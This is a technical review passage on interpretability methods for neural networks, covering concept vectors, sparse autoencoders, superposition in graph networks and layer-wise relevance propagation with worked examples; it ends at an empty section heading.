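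But counting only the signs of S makes the score unstable. Suppose the gradient is (0, 1) for every image. Then the vector v = (1, 0.01) scores 100% and v = (1, −0.01) scores 0%, although the two are almost identical and neither has much effect on the class. Drawing different random photographs could be enough to change one vector into the other. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes the score's large variance to this all-or-nothing step, and notes that averaging over several vectors takes more computation and gives underconfident scores. Researchers also fit the vectors in different ways. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software trains a support vector machine by default, while a simpler method subtracts the mean activities of the random examples from those of the concept examples.

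*Explaining Explainability* adds that concept vectors can be inconsistent from one layer to the next, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the image. Position can matter because the method flattens a convolutional layer into one list, with an entry for each channel at each location. Sets and graphs have no fixed locations, so the method has to use either the vectors of individual elements or nodes, or the pooled vector.

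### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reproduce a layer's activities x from a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active entries of z, and λ sets their balance. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. In both versions, each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, and z_j is the strength of that direction for a given input.

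The triangle from the previous section, in which three features share two units at 120 degrees to one another, shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ and keeps only the largest entry. If feature 2 occurs alone, the layer holds (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the autoencoder keeps the 1 and reconstructs the layer exactly. If features 1 and 2 occur together, the dot product for each falls to 0.5, as before, and the autoencoder can keep only one of them.

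The method needs many activations but no labels, and *Position* (2025) recommends it for discovering unknown concepts. However, a second run may produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared autoencoders across seeds, models, layers and sizes. The features that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer and preserve the model's predictions. The others individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, these unstable features spanned much the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. The difference between runs was often only in the axes used to describe a subspace, as when a layer is rotated. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several seeds, and these explained as much of the variance.

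A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for any particular feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In a larger one, a single feature may split into several narrower ones, or a narrow feature may take over some of the cases in which a general one should be active. Barez and colleagues list both as known failure modes. There is no obvious size at which to stop, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that nobody has said precisely what a complete set of features would be. A single behaviour can also involve many features. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment on a small Google language model in which changing whether it refused requests required removing 2,538 features, and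 backup features became active when others were suppressed.

### Units that detect concepts in graph models

The first detailed study of the inside of graph models examined single units. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) adapted the overlap score that Network Dissection had used on images. A unit in a graph model has one activity per node, so they defined a concept as a yes-or-no property of a node, such as "has this atom type" or "is next to an atom of this type". They searched for matching concepts by combining simple ones with "and", "or" and "not", keeping the ten best candidates at each step. To score a candidate, they multiplied the overlap between the unit's active nodes and the nodes with that property by the share of the unit's total activity on nodes with that property, so a perfect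 match scored 1.

They trained networks with three message-passing layers on four standard datasets. For MUTAG, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, one unit detected carbon rings and at least three detected NO₂ groups, which are known to cause mutations. For IMDB-Binary, where the task is to tell action films from romances, nearly all active units responded to a node's degree (its number of neighbours). A unit that marked nodes with at most 7 neighbours counted towards action, and one that marked nodes with at most 5 counted towards romance. Many units in that network had a perfect score of 1.

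The results were less clear for MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, a dataset of discussion threads. Most units scored around 0.5, including the most important ones. Xuanyuan and colleagues could not measure importance by removing units, because so many were redundant. They instead used the variance of a unit's contributions to the different classes, which shows whether the unit helps to distinguish the classes but still counts duplicates separately.

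MUTAG networks trained for 100 passes through the data had considerably more interpretable units than those trained for 400, although their test accuracy was the same. In networks with ten layers, interpretability also fell from one layer to the next. Xuanyuan and colleagues found their units more interpretable than those in earlier work on images and language, and attributed this to the shallowness of graph networks, so their result may not carry over to deep ones.

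### Measuring how directions overlap

A unit that scores 0.5 might belong to several directions at once. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, studied this with synthetic graphs, where they knew exactly which concepts the networks needed. To find graph-level directions, they computed a centroid for each class by averaging the pooled vectors of all test graphs that belonged only to that class. For node-level concepts, and some graph-level ones, they trained linear probes and used each probe's weight vector w as the direction. They kept a probe only if its AUC was at least 0.60, and a centroid only if the network recognised its class at least half the time and did not usually confuse it with another.

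The next step is to count how many dimensions these directions really use. Stack them into a matrix C. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the set extends along each of its own main axes. Dividing each by their total gives shares p_i, and the effective rank is

EffRank(C) = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Two equal singular values, with the rest zero, give an effective rank of 2. If one is much larger than the other, the result is closer to 1. The superposition index divides the number of directions k by the effective rank:

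SI = k / EffRank(C).

The triangle has three directions in two equally used dimensions, so its index is 1.5. An index of 1 means that each direction can have its own dimension.

A third measure asks how evenly the directions spread out in the space they use. Let c be the average squared cosine between pairs of directions and d the effective rank, rounded up. Random directions would give c = 1/d on average. The lowest possible value, known as the Welch bound, is c_min = (k − d)/(d(k − 1)), or 0 if k is less than d. The Welch-normalised overlap is then

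WNO = (c − c_min) / (1/d − c_min),

so 0 is the best possible packing and 1 is no better than random. For the triangle, every squared cosine is 0.25, which equals the bound, and the overlap is 0. If the three directions instead lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, c is 0.58 and the overlap is 1.33, worse than random.

Neither number changes when the layer is rotated, so both are suitable for comparing networks. But c is an average over pairs and can hide features that coincide, so it is worth checking individual pairs as well. For example, if two features share one direction and two others share a perpendicular one, the average squared cosine is 1/3. This equals the Welch bound, so the overlap is 0 even though no probe could separate two features that share a direction.

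### Sixteen classes and a widening layer

In the first experiment, every graph was a chain of 20 nodes. About a tenth of the nodes were blank, and each of the others had one of 16 types. A class was present if two neighbouring nodes both had its type. Since the shape never varied, any differences in overlap had to come from the node types and the network. Pertl and colleagues trained three kinds of network, with 16 random seeds for each setting. A GCN takes a normalised sum of the neighbours' vectors. A GIN adds the vectors up and passes the result through a small neural network. A GAT weights each neighbour by learned attention.

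Widening the last hidden layer produced the same three phases in all three architectures. At first, both the superposition index and the overlap fell. Near a width of 16, where there was one channel per class, both rose. In still wider layers, they fell again and did not rise after that.

Pertl and colleagues explained the bump by proposing that a network can use extra width either to spread its existing directions further apart or to form new ones. At first it mostly spreads them, but around a width of 16 the new capacity goes into features that the network had not yet learned. Once it has learned them all, it mostly spreads directions again. In support of this, the peak usually came where the number of learned features stopped growing and the test loss levelled off. This explanation of the timing is plausible, but they did not test it by holding the number of features fixed.

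In wide layers the class centroids came close to perfect packing, with an index near 1 and an overlap near 0, but the node-level directions often stayed at random packing or worse. The node-level probes covered 32 concepts, counting each node's own type and the types of its neighbors, so a layer of 16 channels could not have given each concept its own dimension. The training objective also rewards separation only in the final output, so concepts can stay mixed at the nodes as long as pooling and the last layer separate them.

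### Four cycles in sixteen channels

The second experiment ruled out too little room as an explanation. Each graph contained some combination of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, joined by short paths. The only information at a node was its degree, so the network had to recognise the cycles from the connections. It had to decide whether the graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contained both a square and a pentagon. The networks had three layers with 16 channels each, and Pertl and colleagues trained each architecture 250 times with different seeds.

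In most runs, at least one pair of probe directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9, meaning that the lines along them were less than 26 degrees apart. Two random directions in 16 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.25, and 16 channels have enough room for the directions for all four kinds of cycle to be at right angles. The table gives the share of runs with at least one such closely aligned pair, for probes that predict whether a node is inside a given cycle (node level) and whether the graph contains one (graph level).

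| Network | Pooling | Node level | Graph level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Max | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Max | 63.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Max | 41.2% | 9.2% |

With mean pooling, all four node-level directions nearly coincided in 15.1% of GCN runs, as if the network had a single feature for "cycle". More often, the triangle direction aligned with the square direction, or the pentagon direction with the hexagon direction. Many of these networks were highly accurate despite the overlap at the nodes.

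The cause lies in how message passing works. If one ignores the nonlinearities, a network with L layers computes

H ≈ Σ Ãᵏ X Θ_k, summed over k from 0 to L.

Here X holds the starting values of the nodes, Ã is the table of connections (rescaled by degree), and Θ_k is a set of learned weights. Multiplying X by Ãᵏ combines the values that reach each node along walks of k steps. The diagonal entries of Ãᵏ count closed walks, which return to the node they started from. A node in a triangle can return in three steps by going round it. A node in a square can return in four, but any node can also do that by stepping to a neighbour and back twice. Detectors for different cycles therefore rely on many of the same short walks, and cycles of similar length share the most. Three layers cover only three steps, so the network cannot follow a hexagon all the way round and must detect it from shorter pieces.

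This kind of sharing looks more like what Ivanov and colleagues call structural interference than like packing unrelated features together to save space, because a triangle and a square are similar at the level of a single node. An autoencoder that forced them onto separate directions could hide that similarity.

Pooling rearranged the directions to suit the task. In GINs with mean pooling, the graph-level direction for triangles aligned with the one for hexagons, which were paired with triangles in the first question. The directions for squares and pentagons were opposed. Pertl and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps the network reject graphs that contain only one member of a pair.

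### What the choice of pooling changes

Max pooling favors keeping concepts on separate channels. Suppose triangles and hexagons each raise the same channel by 1. Adding the signals gives 2 when both are present and 1 when only one is, so a threshold can tell the cases apart. Averaging works similarly for graphs of the same size. Max pooling gives 1 in both cases, so the network can't detect the combination from that channel.

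As the table shows, node-level sharing fell in all three architectures after the switch to max pooling. But each figure comes from at most 250 runs, so the small falls for GAT and GIN could easily be chance, and only GCN's drop of 9 points is convincing. At the graph level, sharing fell by more than half for GCN but rose for GIN and GAT. GIN's rise from 1.1% to 9.2% is too large to dismiss as chance, but GAT's is not. Max pooling therefore does not reliably reduce overlap between features.

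The choice of pooling function has a clearer effect on whether features line up with individual channels. Mean pooling treats all rotations of a layer alike, while max pooling takes the maximum of each channel separately. Pertl and colleagues measured alignment by dividing the largest entry of each direction by its length and averaging the results, so the direction (1, 0) scores 1 and (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71. They then tested pooling functions with an exponent p, which give the mean at p = 1 and approach the maximum as p grows. On the 16-class task, alignment generally rose with p, though it sometimes dipped above p = 2 in narrow layers, where training became less stable.

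The gradients help explain the rise. During training, the update that reaches a node's activity x is proportional to |x|^(p−1). With p = 1 all nodes get the same update, but with p = 3 an activity of 2 gets four times the update of an activity of 1. Large values on one channel therefore tend to grow. Sharper pooling of the whole graph mainly aligned the graph-level directions. Using the sharper function inside the last message-passing layer aligned the node-level directions too, and reduced the number of features per dimension there.

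Some networks also did not use their full width. Their pooled vectors occupied fewer dimensions than the number of features the network had learned, so some features had to share dimensions. One reason is that a ReLU can set a channel to zero for every graph in the dataset, which removes that dimension. A leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, made this much less common. The loss function may also keep a network from using an extra dimension. Three classes at 120 degrees in a plane point away from one another, which helps to separate them. Moving one class slightly into a third dimension brings it closer to a right angle with the other two, which raises the loss before the new dimension starts to help.

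The graphs in the experiment were simpler than real ones. Their cycles never shared a node, and each cycle joined the rest of the graph at a single anchor node with extra neighbours. A network could partly recognise a cycle by how far its nodes lie from the anchor, which would not work for a molecule with fused rings. The AUC threshold of 0.60 is also low, so two weak probes, one for triangles and one for squares, might point the same way because both detect some general feature of being in a cycle. The percentages may therefore be quite different for networks trained on molecules or social networks, although the argument about short walks applies to any message-passing model.

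### Larger models of graphs and sets

Results from a full-sized graph model are more encouraging about what directions can reveal. GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, passes messages between 40,962 nodes spread over the globe, with 512 channels at each node. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's eighth layer, using 40 years of weather records. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, at most 32 of which could be active at a node.

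To look for a tropical cyclone feature, they compared each feature with maps on which people had marked cyclones. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single unit scored 0.01. F1 combines the share of cyclones found with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, so 0.48 is a strong result for a feature that nobody trained to find them. Comparing the feature with a linear probe on all 512 channels, rather than with single units, would have been a harder test of whether finding the direction required an autoencoder.

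MacMillan and Ouellette also checked that the features came from training and not just from the weather data. Autoencoders trained on a GraphCast with random weights also found daily and seasonal rhythms, but their features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe and matched weather patterns less well. Some features of the trained model followed the layout of its grid instead of the weather. Some nodes in this grid have more and longer connections than others, but the autoencoder treated all nodes alike. Image networks have no direct counterpart to this problem because their grids are regular.

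In a forecast of Hurricane Ida in 2021, strengthening the cyclone feature produced a stronger storm and weakening it produced a weaker one, mostly along a similar path. Wind and pressure stayed in physical balance except when the feature was increased by half, which produced a runaway storm. This shows that the direction affects the output, though MacMillan and Ouellette left open whether the balance comes from the feature itself or from later layers correcting an imbalance caused by the change.

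In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) compared autoencoders with other ways of choosing directions. Their graph model simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. They created a target flow by shifting the model's predictions by a fixed number of time steps, then steered the model towards it by adjusting pairs of oscillating features. This reduced the error by 26.1% with autoencoder features, by 16.0% with the directions of greatest variance and by 4.1% with the raw channels. Simply scaling features or holding them at a fixed value either had no effect or made the error much larger, so the autoencoder's advantage depended on an edit that suited the physics.

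There is less evidence for sets. *Hyperbolic Contrastive Learning for Hierarchical 3D Point Cloud Embedding* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,560 directions on the features of point clouds. About 30% of the directions were often active, at different levels for different classes of object, but the paper left interpreting them to future work. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, applied the method to a model that reconstructs three-dimensional objects, and found that its features tended to be either on or off rather than vary continuously.

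Probes have revealed more about a model of particle jets, the sprays of particles that follow high-energy collisions. Such models treat a jet as an unordered cloud of particles (*Why Is Attention Sparse In Particle Transformer?*, 2025). In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied one that distinguishes jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones. When they applied the model's own final classifier to each layer, the decision seemed to appear suddenly in a late block. But new probes trained on each layer could separate the two kinds of jet in earlier layers, with an AUC of about 0.97. The late block had mostly rotated existing information into the directions that the final classifier uses.

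Other probes showed that the model encoded two-pronged patterns in the jet more clearly than three-pronged ones, although a top quark decays into three parts. The top quark's decay first produces a W boson, which decays into two parts, and Rai and Ganguly infer that the model had learned the easier task of recognising this boson.

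## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one prediction at a time. It divides the output score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units one layer further down, and continues until the score reaches the inputs. Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which look for directions in a network that a person can name, LRP doesn't require naming anything inside the network.

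Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted each pixel to have a score that was positive if the pixel was evidence for the class and negative if it was evidence against it, and they wanted the scores to add up to the classifier's output.

### The general rule

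Suppose that unit i has activity a_i and feeds unit j through a connection of weight w_ij. Its contribution is z_ij = a_i·w_ij, and the total input to j is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias. If j has relevance R_j, LRP sends a share s_ij of it down each connection. A unit's own relevance is the sum of what arrives from above:

R_(i←j) = s_ij · R_j
R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

If the shares at each unit add up to 1, the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as ReLU. A unit with zero activity receives no relevance because it contributes nothing to the layer above.

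Bach and colleagues defined LRP by these constraints and left the exact shares open. Conservation alone rules out very little. As Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, one could spread the score evenly over all the pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and the total would still be right. The shares therefore have to depend on what the network did with the input. The simplest choice, the 0 rule, makes them proportional to the contributions:

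s_ij = z_ij / z_j.

### One network, several answers

This network has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
y = 3h₁ + h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 4 and the output is 7. The hidden units contribute 3 and 4 to the output, so those are their relevances. The next step divides each of them between the inputs:

- The contributions to h₁ are 2 and −1, which add up to 1. The shares are therefore 2 and −1, and the relevance of 3 becomes 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂.
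- The contributions to h₂ are 2 and 2, so each input gets half of its relevance of 4.

Adding these up gives 8 for the first input and −1 for the second. Multiplying each input by the gradient of the output gives the same result, since the gradient is (4, −1). To see why, suppose that an active ReLU unit j has relevance a_j·g_j, where g_j is the gradient of the output with respect to its activity. Its activity equals z_j, so the 0 rule sends (a_i·w_ij / z_j)·z_j·g_j = a_i·w_ij·g_j down to unit i. Summing over j gives a_i times the gradient for unit i, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the inputs. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) proved this equivalence for networks built from ReLU and max-pooling units in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. In such networks, LRP differs from gradient times input only under rules other than the 0 rule.

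The 0 rule can also produce huge shares when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99.9, their total is 0.1 and the shares are 1,000 and −999. The ε rule limits this by adding a constant to the denominator:

s_ij = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)).

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 500 and −499.5. They add up to 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance disappears.

The γ rule instead strengthens the positive weights. If w⁺ is the weight when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

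s_ij = a_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ_i a_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺).

The z⁺ rule ignores negative weights altogether:

s_ij = a_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_i a_i·w_ij⁺.

For h₁, γ = 1 doubles the first contribution to 4 and leaves the second at −1, so the relevance of 3 splits into 4 and −1 instead of 6 and −3. The z⁺ rule assigns all 3 to x₁. The relevance of h₂ splits into 2 and 2 under both rules.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
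|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| ε = 1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| γ = 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| z⁺ | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The total stays at 7 under three of these rules, but the second input, x₂, changes from evidence against the output to evidence for it. With the γ rule, its relevance passes through 0 at γ = 0.25. Anyone who reports that an input supported a prediction therefore has to report the rule too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend reporting such choices for every attribution method, since none is free of assumptions.

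Removing the inputs one at a time doesn't settle which answer is right. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 5, as the z⁺ rule would suggest, but setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 1, as the 0 rule would suggest. No rule that conserves relevance could match both changes, because the relevances must add up to 7 and the changes add up to 5 − 1 = 4.

### Deriving the rules from root points

Montavon and colleagues described the original choice of rules as mainly heuristic and looked for a firmer basis. They used a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function at one point from its value and slopes at another. If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, then

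f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i),

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a photograph of a building, a good root point might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. But it is slow to search for a root point of a whole network, and Bach and colleagues noted that a search close to the image may find a point that looks the same to a person. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each unit separately, because a single unit has roots that are easy to find.

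In the example, h₁ contributes 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to the output. Its slopes are 3 and −3, and any point with x₁ = x₂ is a root. Three choices of root give three different rules:

| Root point for h₁ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the origin | 6, −3 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5), the nearest root | 1.5, 1.5 | w² |
| (1, 1), reached by lowering only x₁ | 3, 0 | z⁺ |

The w² rule makes the shares proportional to the squared weights. Over the whole network, it gives 2.3 to the first input and 4.7 to the second, which reverses their order. However, the nearest root for h₂ is (1.2, −0.6), and a negative value is impossible if the inputs are the activities of ReLU units. The z⁺ rule avoids this by reaching a root only by lowering inputs with positive weights, and never below 0. For pixels, which have both a lower and an upper limit, Montavon and colleagues derived another rule that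 keeps the root within those limits. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 2, this rule gives 4 to the first and 3 to the second.

Montavon and colleagues proved that the w², z⁺ and pixel rules conserve relevance and never make it negative in a network with one hidden layer, provided that no bias is positive and the inputs lie in the range for which each rule was derived. They tested this on a network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting larger digit. The total relevance matched the output as predicted, and the pixel rule produced somewhat blurred maps that covered the whole digit. Maps based on squared gradients put considerable relevance on the empty border.

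The theory has gaps. Requiring relevance to be non-negative assumes that no input lowers the output, but in the example x₂ lowers h₁. Some units have no root among the possible inputs, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which is never zero if the inputs can't be negative. In deeper networks, a hidden unit's relevance also depends on the layers above it, so Montavon and colleagues had to approximate it as a function of the layer below. Each unit also has its own root. The z⁺ result of (5, 2) uses (1, 1) as the root for h₁ and (0, 0) for h₂, so it does not compare the input with a single baseline.

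### Every rule as a choice of reference

Gibaru and Nyiri found a more general derivation in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one place to another at the lowest cost. They treat relevance as a flow in which as much leaves each hidden unit as enters it. To define a rule, one picks a reference value ρ_ij for each connection, based on the activities in the forward pass. They then look for the flow that conserves relevance and minimises the relative entropy, a measure of how far its shares differ from those of the reference. There is exactly one such flow, and its shares are

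s_ij = ρ_ij / Σ_i ρ_ij.

Using the contributions themselves as the reference gives the 0 rule, and using only their positive parts gives the z⁺ rule. But the minimum is always zero, so the optimisation only reproduces the shares of the chosen reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee faithfulness.

The derivation does show that another of Bach and colleagues' rules, the αβ rule, relies on an unstated condition, that each unit has both positive and negative contributions. The rule divides α times a unit's relevance among its positive contributions and β times its relevance among its negative ones, with α + β = 1. A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. If a unit has no negative contributions, implementations usually drop the second part, and the unit then passes on twice its relevance. This happens at the output and at h₂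 in the example, so the inputs end up with 20 and 2, a total of 22 instead of 7. Gibaru and Nyiri's correction divides all of the relevance among the positive contributions at such units, which restores the result to 8 and −1.

They also derived a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, by comparing the size of the flow on each connection, rather than its share, with the reference. On the image classifier VGG-16, it was less faithful than the z⁺ rule and took 22 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.16. Multiplying a hidden unit's activity by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant also changes the method's results, although it leaves the network's output unchanged.

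### Biases and sudden jumps

Biases take part of the relevance away from the inputs. If h₁ in the example were ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), it would equal 2 and the output would be 10. Under the 0 rule, the inputs would still get 8 and −1, and the remaining 3 would go to the bias. One can redistribute that 3 over the inputs, but nothing in the network favors one division over another.

This share can be very large. Gibaru and Nyiri measured it on VGG-16 with 200 photographs. They also tested faithfulness by blurring patches of each photograph, either from most to least relevant or in the opposite order. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall much faster when the most relevant patches are blurred first. The last column gives the area between the two score curves, which was about zero for a random map.

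| Rule | Score left to biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 |
| αβ (2, −1), corrected | 32% | 20% | 0.431 |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 |

All three rules conserved the score almost perfectly once the biases were counted. Under the 0 rule, positive and negative pixel relevances largely cancelled, so their sum was only 8% of the score. The other two rules were much more faithful, but their maps ranked the pixels almost identically for the two highest-scoring classes.

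The 0 rule is also sensitive to tiny changes in the input. In the example network without biases, the input (1, 1) leaves h₁ at 0, and the relevances are 1 and 2. If x₁ rises to 1.001, h₁ becomes active and the relevances jump to about 4 and −1, although the output rises only from 3 to 3.004. Under the z⁺ rule, the same change moves the relevances only from (1, 2) to (1.004, 2). When Gibaru and Nyiri added very faint noise to photographs, the typical 0-rule map changed by 1.5% and the typical z⁺ map by 0.06%.

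The z⁺ rule can lose relevance when hidden activities can be negative, as in the newer image network ConvNeXt. Some ConvNeXt units add two negative contributions, so there is no positive one to receive the relevance. The rule lost 45% of the score in the median photograph, until Gibaru and Nyiri let those units pass relevance to their negative contributions.

People often mix rules within a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, used the ε rule for the fully connected classification layer and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. This can produce clearer maps, but there are more choices to make and report.

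### Normalisation and attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention and layer normalization layers, which the rules so far don't cover. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that both cause gradient times input to break conservation. Some set and graph models, such as the Set Transformer and GAT, also use attention, so they have the same problem.

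A normalisation layer rescales a list of activities to a standard size. One common version divides each activity by the root mean square of the list. For (3, 4) the root mean square is 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54 for this output. These add up to zero because doubling both inputs also doubles the divisor, leaving the output unchanged. Ali and colleagues instead treat the divisor as a constant, which assigns all 0.85 to the first input and conserves relevance. But this ignores how the second input reduced the output by increasing the divisor.

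An attention layer updates each token (a word or part of a word) with information from other tokens. It computes a weight for each token and outputs the weighted sum of their values. Suppose two tokens have values of 5 and 10 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They contribute 4 and 2, so the output is 6. Ali and colleagues hold the weights fixed as well, so the tokens receive relevance scores of 4 and 2. The explanation therefore shows how much each token contributed, but not why the first token had a larger weight.

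AttnLRP, a method from 2024, tries to include this. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, it divides the relevance of each product equally between the two numbers multiplied. In the example, the values receive 2 and 1, and the attention weights also receive 2 and 1. Next, the relevance of the weights has to pass through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores u_i into weights A_i that add up to 1. AttnLRP uses gradient times input for this step:

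R(u_i) = u_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_j R(A_j)).

Raw scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The first raw score receives a relevance of 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55, and the second receives 0. The negative sign makes sense because paying more attention to the first token, which has the lower value, would reduce the output. However, the total relevance has changed from 3 to −0.55 across the softmax. Arras and colleagues justify this loss by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, since softmax outputs are positive even when all the inputs are zero.

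Arras and colleagues also showed that software can compute both versions with ordinary gradients. It runs the model as usual but marks certain quantities as constants, such as the divisor in a normalisation layer or half of each product in AttnLRP. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives the LRP scores. Their implementation of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

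### Results on text

LRP moved from images to text before transformers became common. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to text classifiers, including a convolutional network, to find the words behind a decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers, but stopped the backward pass at the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) to find which ones mattered. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes token relevance with AttnLRP's rules while a multimodal model is running.

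Arras and colleagues compared methods on subject-verb agreement because they knew the right explanation for it. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet are", the model should choose "are" because of "keys", not "cabinet". They explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb on about 29,000 samples of real text, counting only those where the model chose correctly. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens was part of the subject.

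| Method | BERT-large | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 64% | 78% | 89% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 56% | 82% | 75% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 89% | 61% |
| Size of the gradient | 56% | 58% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 21% | 32% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit is a related method that also divides up the output score but does not trace relevance back through the fully connected blocks. The best method depended on the model family. AttnLRP did best on Llama and BERT-large, and tied with the size of the gradient on the smaller BERT. On GPT-2 it did worse than both ALTI-Logit and the version of LRP that holds attention fixed. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components. Until it is explained, a good result on one transformer is only weak evidence that the same rules will work on another.

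The test also assumes that a model that answers correctly relied on the subject. If it used another clue in the sentence, a faithful explanation would highlight that clue and score badly. The large gap between the LRP methods and gradient times input still shows that the special treatment of normalisation and attention matters here. Gradient times input came close to random on GPT-2 and did only moderately better on Llama.

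### Applying LRP to any network automatically

New architectures used to require new LRP code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which avoids this by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows this graph backwards from the output and applies the matching rule to each operation.

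The main difficulty is that the software saves only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of c = a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so the software doesn't store their values, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds saved values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and applies the steps it had postponed. The running time still grows with network size at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

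Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 kinds of operation and checked them against 15 networks for images, text and sound. The rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in those networks. None of the networks was a set model or a graph neural network. Coverage means only that an operation has a rule, and they tested faithfulness on four of the 15 networks.

Two of those four answer questions about a passage of text. The most relevant token was inside the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This may be an easy test, because one would expect the words of the answer to matter a great deal to a model that has just selected them. On images, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 for faithfulness on VGG-16, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP program, and matched AttnLRP's 1.46 on a vision transformer. (The scores measure the same kind of area as Gibaru and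 Nyiri's, but the set-ups differ too much to compare them.)

Even with automation, users still have to choose the rules. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and sent no relevance through the softmax. For additions, they suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. If 3 + (−1) = 2 has a relevance of 2, the 3 receives 1.5 and the −1 receives 0.5, whereas the 0 rule would give them 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues had used a similar division as an example of a rule that conserves relevance but is unrealistic, because it gives every input a relevance with the same sign as the output.

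### Sending relevance through chosen units

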